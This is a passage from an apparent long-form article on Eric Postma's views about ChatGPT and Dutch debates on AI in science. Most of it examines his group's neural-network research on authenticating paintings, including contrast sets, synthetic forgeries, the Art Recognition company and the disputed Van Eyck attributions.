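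Postma is not known to have responded to either, and no interview with him or op-ed by him about ChatGPT has turned up in the national press. His theory implies that signatories like Hinton, who understand the technology, must be misjudging people and society. They may well be wrong about how quickly companies will adopt AI or how governments will react. But they also fear that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and knowing more about society would not tell them whether it will.

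There is little sign that his view changed later. In 2024 he stood in for Emile Aarts at the Eindhoven lecture. The question in the announcement, whether AI would lead humanity "to the brink of disaster", came from the organisers, Studium Generale Eindhoven. A slide in *Introductie tot AI & ChatGPT* (2025), a workshop by students from Eindhoven, seems to attribute to him the prediction that AI is here to stay and will turn education even more upside down, but the layout leaves some doubt about whose words they are, and the slide gives no source. If the words are his, they fit his earlier remark about a tsunami better than the one about a PR stunt.

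### Riding the wave

Postma's advice in the June interview was that if a tsunami is coming, it is better to get into the sea and ride the swell than to stand on the beach. He placed Tilburg University "comfortably offshore" and mentioned opportunities such as optimising the energy market and lightening the burden on medical care. He did not name any harm that ChatGPT might do, which is perhaps unsurprising in an interview about the strengths of a department with more than 80 researchers.

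Comparing AI to a tsunami makes it look more inevitable than it is, because people decide which AI systems they build, buy and allow. Postma knew this, as he had called in 2020 for independent checks on AI.

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist in Nijmegen, wants universities to make such choices far more critically. In *Waardengedreven AI*, Van Rooij (2025) objected to the push to integrate AI into universities without the consent of staff and students. She also accused scientists of "whitewashing" if they profit from the hype without saying what goes wrong. That charge doesn't entirely fit Postma, who did speak of a PR stunt, but in his advice he assumes much of what she disputes.

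In *What if AI turns out to be really good at science?*, the Amsterdam columnist Han van der Maas describes asking Claude for a computer simulation to test an explanation for a pattern in reading data. Claude replied that a mathematical approach might also be possible, and Van der Maas told it to go ahead. He has not submitted the result because he no longer knows who the author is.

The Rathenau Instituut, which advises the Dutch parliament on science and technology, found experts deeply divided over such uses. It used interviews and document analysis to draw up three desirable futures for the next ten to fifteen years (Rathenau Instituut, 2026). In one, generative AI speeds up science; in another, it helps make science more widely shared; and in the third, science remains a craft. About 25 experts met on 31 March 2026 to discuss policies (Rathenau Instituut, *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst*,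 2026).

The final report appeared that autumn. *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* (Monterie, 2026) describes its scenarios for 2040, which range from very limited use, with a legal ban on irresponsible applications, to science reorganised around the technology. The experts have to decide whether research should accelerate or slow down, how closely it should work with companies, and whether to invest in Dutch or European infrastructure.

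Better knowledge of AI would help with some of this, such as estimating how reliable AI-written papers are. It would have helped even more with an earlier disagreement in the Rathenau Instituut's *Rathenau Scan* (2024) between experts who thought AI threatened human survival and others who found this exaggerated. But people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about whether science should be fast or remain a craft, and Postma's theory of misconceptions doesn't help resolve that disagreement. According to Monterie, the institute wants them to choose soon because otherwise they will no longer have a choice.

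## Deep learning for authenticating paintings, 2015 to 2026

Postma and his colleagues had to decide in advance what their brushstroke methods of the 2000s would measure. In 2015 he, his doctoral student Nanne van Noord and the conservator Ella Hendriks instead trained a convolutional network to identify the maker of an artwork. Such a network slides many small filters across an image and learns during training which patterns the filters should respond to. *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers* (Schaerf, Popovici and Postma, 2023) gives the 2015 network's accuracy as 78%, averaged over artists so that those with the most works didn't dominate.

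That task is attribution, where the network picks one artist from a fixed list. It is of limited use against forgers because they aren't on the list. If a network has to choose between Van Gogh, Cézanne and Matisse, it will probably assign a good fake Van Gogh to Van Gogh. Authentication is a yes-or-no question about one artist, so the network must also be trained on paintings that aren't by that artist, which researchers call the contrast set.

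### What counts as "not a Van Gogh"

For the 2023 study, Schaerf, Popovici and Postma collected images of 654 authentic Van Goghs. They used the standard catalogue by Jacob de la Faille and left out works that experts now doubt. This was sensible, since the catalogue had once included many of Wacker's forgeries.

Their standard contrast set had 669 images. Only 69 were imitations, including copies by followers and known forgeries. The other 600 were "proxies", paintings by artists such as Cézanne and Toulouse-Lautrec who worked in a related style but were not imitating Van Gogh.

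The program divides a large image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and a medium-sized one into 2 by 2, and adds a square taken from the whole picture. The small squares show brushwork, and the large one shows composition. The network gives each square a score between 0 (not Van Gogh) and 1 (Van Gogh), and the painting's score is the average. If four squares score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the painting scores 0.7 and counts as genuine. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the paintings into training and test sets. They kept all squares from one painting in the same set so that the network could not recognise a test painting from another piece of the same canvas.

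They compared convolutional networks with transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. For each small piece of an image, a transformer calculates how relevant other pieces are and mixes in information from the relevant ones, so it can relate distant parts of a picture more easily than a convolutional network can. They used the Swin Transformer, which does this within small windows to save computation, then shifts the windows in the next layer so that information can cross their borders. Each network had already learned to classify ordinary photographs before the researchers adjusted all its weights by training it on the paintings.

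EfficientNet, a convolutional network, did best with the standard contrast set, classifying 92.5% of paintings correctly. But it recognised only 53% of the imitations, even though each imitation counted ten times as much as a proxy during training. The good overall score came mainly from the proxies, which made up about 90% of the contrast set.

The researchers therefore built a "refined" contrast set of 137 imitations by removing all the proxies and adding 68 pictures from auction archives, most of them catalogued as "After Vincent van Gogh". Two of the added pictures were catalogued as "Attributed to" Van Gogh, which auctioneers normally use for works that are probably by the artist, so they may be in the wrong set. The table shows the percentage of paintings that two networks of similar size classified correctly.

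| Paintings in the test | EfficientNet | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set: genuine | 95.4 | 91.2 |
| Standard set: proxies | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| Standard set: imitations | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| Refined set: genuine | 95.6 | 87.5 |
| Refined set: imitations | 73.2 | 84.2 |

"Genuine" means different things with the two contrast sets. With the standard set, it mostly means that a painting looks more like a Van Gogh than like a Cézanne or a Toulouse-Lautrec, which is also true of a competent fake. With the refined set, it means that the painting looks more like a Van Gogh than like the work of his imitators, which is closer to what a worried buyer wants to know. But the refined set might not have helped the Van Gogh Museum with its falsely signed view of the IJ, because the painter wasn't imitating anyone. Choosing a contrast set requires first guessing what a doubtful painting might be if it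 isn't genuine.

The Swin network's score on imitations rose from 53% to 84%, but the test changed along with the training, and the extra pictures from auctions may have been easier to recognise. Testing both versions of the network on the same imitations would have shown whether better training raised the score. The auction pictures could also differ from the others in lighting, resolution or compression, and a network could learn that difference, much as a network meant to detect toothbrushes might learn to detect washbasins instead. Schaerf and colleagues acknowledged that such properties of digital images are a problem.

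The transformer scored slightly higher overall on the refined set, at 85.8% against 84.3%. It caught more imitations but rejected more genuine Van Goghs, so which network is better depends on whether it is worse to accept an imitation or to reject a genuine painting.

### Training on generated forgeries

Training a neural network to detect forgeries takes many examples, and there are too few known forgeries of most artists' work. Forgers rarely imitate lesser-known painters, and museums and dealers often lack good scans of the fakes that exist. Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries*, tried to make up for the shortage with synthetic images produced by generative AI. Postma was one of the six authors.

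They made their imitations in two ways. They gave Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise into a picture step by step, a short description that named the artist, such as a post-impressionist painting of a young boy by Van Gogh. They also used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones, so the first must keep improving. They trained the GAN on 10,380 portraits by many painters and then briefly on portraits by the artist being imitated. When this last step went on too long, the GAN produced near-copies of the training pictures.

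The Van Gogh dataset contained 126 genuine works, 212 proxies and 19 forgeries (11 from Wacker and 8 by John Myatt, a former forger who now sells his fakes legally). The researchers added 30 pictures from each generator. They did the same for Modigliani and Raphael, and also repeated the tests without human-made forgeries in the training set. The next table shows the percentage of human-made forgeries and imitations that Swin Base, the larger of their two networks, recognised with and without pictures from Stable Diffusion.

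| Artist | Real forgeries in training | Real forgeries plus generated | No forgeries in training | Generated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 71 | 87 | 27 | 66 |
| Modigliani | 58 | 55 | 12 | 22 |
| Raphael | 93 | 90 | 1 | 7 |

The gain for Van Gogh is large. The network still recognised about 95% of the genuine works, so the gain didn't come from rejecting everything. Portraits from a GAN without the extra training on Van Gogh helped little or not at all, so the resemblance to his work seems to matter.

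Ostmeyer and colleagues concluded that generated forgeries consistently improve detection, but their own figures for the other two artists, Modigliani and Raphael, don't quite support this. Once real forgeries were in the training set, adding generated ones gained Swin Base almost nothing for either artist, though the smaller network, an EfficientNet, gained a few points. Without real imitations in the training set, neither network recognised more than 16% of the Raphael imitations. Perhaps this is because some of those came from Raphael's own circle, and a picture generated from a short description is a poor substitute for the work of someone who knew his methods.

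Even the Van Gogh result rests on very few forgeries. Each run set aside about 17% of the images for testing, including roughly three forgeries. All 19 forgeries came from two sources, Wacker and Myatt, so a network trained on some of them could have learned to recognise their fakes in particular. The runs with no real forgeries in the training set avoid this problem and show the largest gain. The researchers still advised against relying on generated pictures alone when real forgeries are available.

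The same networks could also learn to detect AI-generated pictures, but mainly those from a generator whose pictures they had been trained on. Without generated pictures in its training, Swin Base detected only 1.4% of the Van Gogh imitations made with Stable Diffusion. Training on GAN portraits raised this to 6%, while training on other pictures from Stable Diffusion raised it to 96%.

### Postma's tie to Art Recognition

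Ludovica Schaerf and Carina Popovici both worked for Art Recognition, a company near Zurich that sells AI analyses of paintings. Popovici, a physicist and former risk analyst at a Swiss bank, co-founded it in 2019 and runs it. The company listed Postma as scientific advisor in 2024 and still does on its *About us* page. According to ERA-LEARN's *Art Authentication using AI*, Art Recognition and Tilburg University's foundation were partners in a European project from May 2020 to November 2022.

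Postma therefore isn't an independent judge of the company's products. The work is still useful, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing the 53% figure, which is poor advertising for the company.

The European project promised reports with a verdict, a probability and an explanation of how the network reached its decision. The explanation has proved the hardest of these to provide. "We can speculate, but we don't really, really know for sure", Popovici told CNN's Oscar Holland in March 2026 (*Masterpiece or cheap copy?*). Others are working on this, including Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), whose *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* presents a method that highlights the areas of a painting that matter most to the result. The method was 95.8% accurate on high-confidence results, a figure that excludes less certain ones.

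A dispute in 2023 had already shown how much a result depends on the comparison works. Researchers at the University of Bradford used facial recognition on a disputed Madonna, the de Brécy Tondo, and concluded that it was "undoubtedly" by the painter of Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. Art Recognition's model gave an 85% chance that the tondo was not by Raphael. The Bradford scientist Hassan Ugail conceded in an opinion piece in Artnet News that his group had not tested known copies or Madonnas by other artists. Without such comparisons, a high similarity may show only that two painters painted the same face. Art Recognition's result wasn't conclusive either. In the tests by Ostmeyer and colleagues, Swin Base rejected about one in five genuine Raphaels.

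### Two versions of Saint Francis

In early February 2026 the Guardian reported that Art Recognition had analysed two nearly identical paintings of Saint Francis of Assisi receiving the stigmata. One belongs to the Philadelphia Museum of Art and the other, which is four times larger, to the Royal Museums of Turin. Each museum attributes its painting to the Flemish painter Jan van Eyck, who died in 1441. *AI on Van Eyck* (Busiakiewicz, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that the company's model gave results of "91% negative" for the Philadelphia picture and "86% negative" for the Turin one.

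There is no evidence that Postma took part in the Van Eyck analysis. The Guardian described Art Recognition as a company that "collaborates on research with Tilburg University", which is true in general. Paint and Painting's *AI challenges attribution of two Van Eyck panels* changed this to say that the analysis was carried out with the university. Postma's research seems to have influenced the method, though. The company combined a convolutional network with a shifted-window transformer, according to Gallerix's *Artificial intelligence casts doubt on Jan van Eyck’s authorship*. Schaerf and colleagues had suggested that such a combination might help a little.

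Maximiliaan Martens, a Van Eyck expert at Ghent University, rejected the result. He told Artnet News, in *Van Eyck Attribution Dispute Pits Art Historians Against A.I. Firm*, that Van Eyck's brushstrokes are barely visible even under a microscope, so he doubted that a model could learn to recognise them. This is a good objection to the company's description of its result, but a weaker one to the method, because a network can use any visible regularity, although nobody knows what it uses if not brushstrokes.

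Martens also thought that the twenty or so surviving Van Eycks were too few to train on, even if the model used every square centimetre. Squares cut from one panel share the same varnish, damage and photograph, so even thousands of them are far from independent examples. The refined Van Gogh experiments used 87 genuine paintings for training, which is already few, and another 30 for testing. A researcher who set aside five Van Eycks for testing would have only about fifteen left for training, and a single mistake on the test would change the score by 20 points. According to Paint and Painting, the model gave Van Eyck's Arnolfini portrait an 89% probability of being authentic. That is reassuring only if the portrait wasn't among the training pictures, and even then the result covers only one painting.

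His objection about the paintings' condition is harder to answer. Restorers have worked on both pictures over nearly six centuries, and the Philadelphia version is on parchment glued to wood, which is unusual for Van Eyck. A model may misclassify such differences as another painter's work. Martens's complaint that the company had not published its methodology in peer-reviewed journals is weaker, because the paper with Postma describes the general method. However, there is no published test of how well the method works on Van Eyck.

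Other experts found the result plausible. Till-Holger Borchert, who directs a museum in Aachen, said it fitted an existing theory that both pictures came from Van Eyck's workshop. The art historian Noah Charney suggested that both were copies of a lost original, though Charney advises Art Recognition, which also sponsors his podcast. But this kind of classifier can only label a picture "by Van Eyck" or "not by Van Eyck", and both labels are poor if Van Eyck designed the picture and assistants painted parts of it.

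Much of the best evidence is also invisible in an ordinary photograph. The Philadelphia museum's volume on the two paintings, *Jan van Eyck*, drew on infrared and tree-ring examinations. The wood of the Philadelphia panel came from the same tree as that of two accepted Van Eyck portraits, which links the picture closely to his workshop but can't show who painted it.

### What "91% negative" means

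The chance that Van Eyck did not paint the picture depends partly on how likely his authorship was before the test. The network has no information about that, so "91% negative" does not mean a 91% chance that he didn't paint it.

The Swin network from the refined Van Gogh experiments wrongly rejects 12.5% of genuine works and correctly rejects 84.2% of imitations. Even with these rates fixed, how often its verdicts are right depends on how many of the tested paintings are genuine. If a museum tests 1,000 paintings, of which 900 are genuine, the network rejects about 113 genuine works and 84 of the 100 imitations, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. If private owners submit 1,000 paintings, of which only 100 are genuine, it accepts about 88 of these and 142 of the 900 imitations, so only 38% of the paintings it accepts are genuine.

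The same reasoning applies to a single score. Suppose the 91% is correct for a group in which half the pictures are genuine. The odds are then 91 to 9, or about 10 to 1, against the picture being genuine. If the experts had good independent reasons to put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour, the two nearly cancel out, and the chance that the picture is genuine is still about 47%. If the experts were evenly divided beforehand, that chance is 9%. In the Van Eyck case, specialists had long disagreed about both panels, so the company's result should count for more than it would against a firm consensus.

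All this assumes that 91% of the pictures with a score of 91% in such a mixed group are inauthentic. To check that, the company would need many paintings of known authorship that the model has not seen, and there are hardly any such Van Eycks. There is reason for caution, because Schaerf and colleagues found that the Swin network, although better overall than EfficientNet, made more wrong predictions with scores close to 0 or 1. Their method also averages the scores of a painting's squares, so a picture with a few very suspicious areas can get the same score as one that is mildly odd all over.

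In 2016, a Dutch research project announced in NICAS's *Scientific Reasoning in Art* proposed combining the evidence about a painting in a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how much each finding should change the probability of a hypothesis. An AI score could be one of these findings if someone had measured how often such scores are wrong.

### The company's reply

Gallerix reported that Popovici declined to comment on Martens's charge that the publicity was damaging the company's reputation. Her general answer to critics is that AI should be a "tool in the toolbox" and that the company's datasets are themselves a product of art-historical scholarship. She has a point. According to an essay published by CODART, a network for curators of Dutch and Flemish art, any comparison is only as good as the works used for it, and their selection is inevitably subjective. That applies to the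 works a connoisseur remembers as well as to a contrast set.

The art historian Sharon Hecker told Holland that artists can change their style from one day to the next, and that outsiders should be able to repeat an analysis with the same data. In Le Soir's *Art Recognition* (2025), Popovici said that artists often keep "signature" patterns despite visible changes in style. Art Recognition could test this by training a model on an artist's early work and trying it on the late work. On Hecker's second point, the company published its Raphael dataset after the dispute over the Tondo.

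Popovici also pointed out that experts had approved Wolfgang Beltracchi's forgeries, which were new works in the style of dead painters, and that her company's models later classified all those it tested as fake. This is encouraging, but the paintings were already known to be fakes, as in Postma's Wacker example, and the result is hard to judge without knowing how many genuine works by the same painters the models would have rejected.

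Art Recognition now presents AI as a "fourth layer" alongside connoisseurship, research into a work's past owners and forensic analysis. The Center for Art Law's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (2025) also calls it a complement to these methods, and Postma gave much the same advice in 2008. But in late 2024 a Swiss auction house used Art Recognition's research to sell a watercolour ascribed to Marianne von Werefkin for which, according to Popovici, there was little other evidence. It sold for 15,000 Swiss francs, and she called the auction a "turning point".
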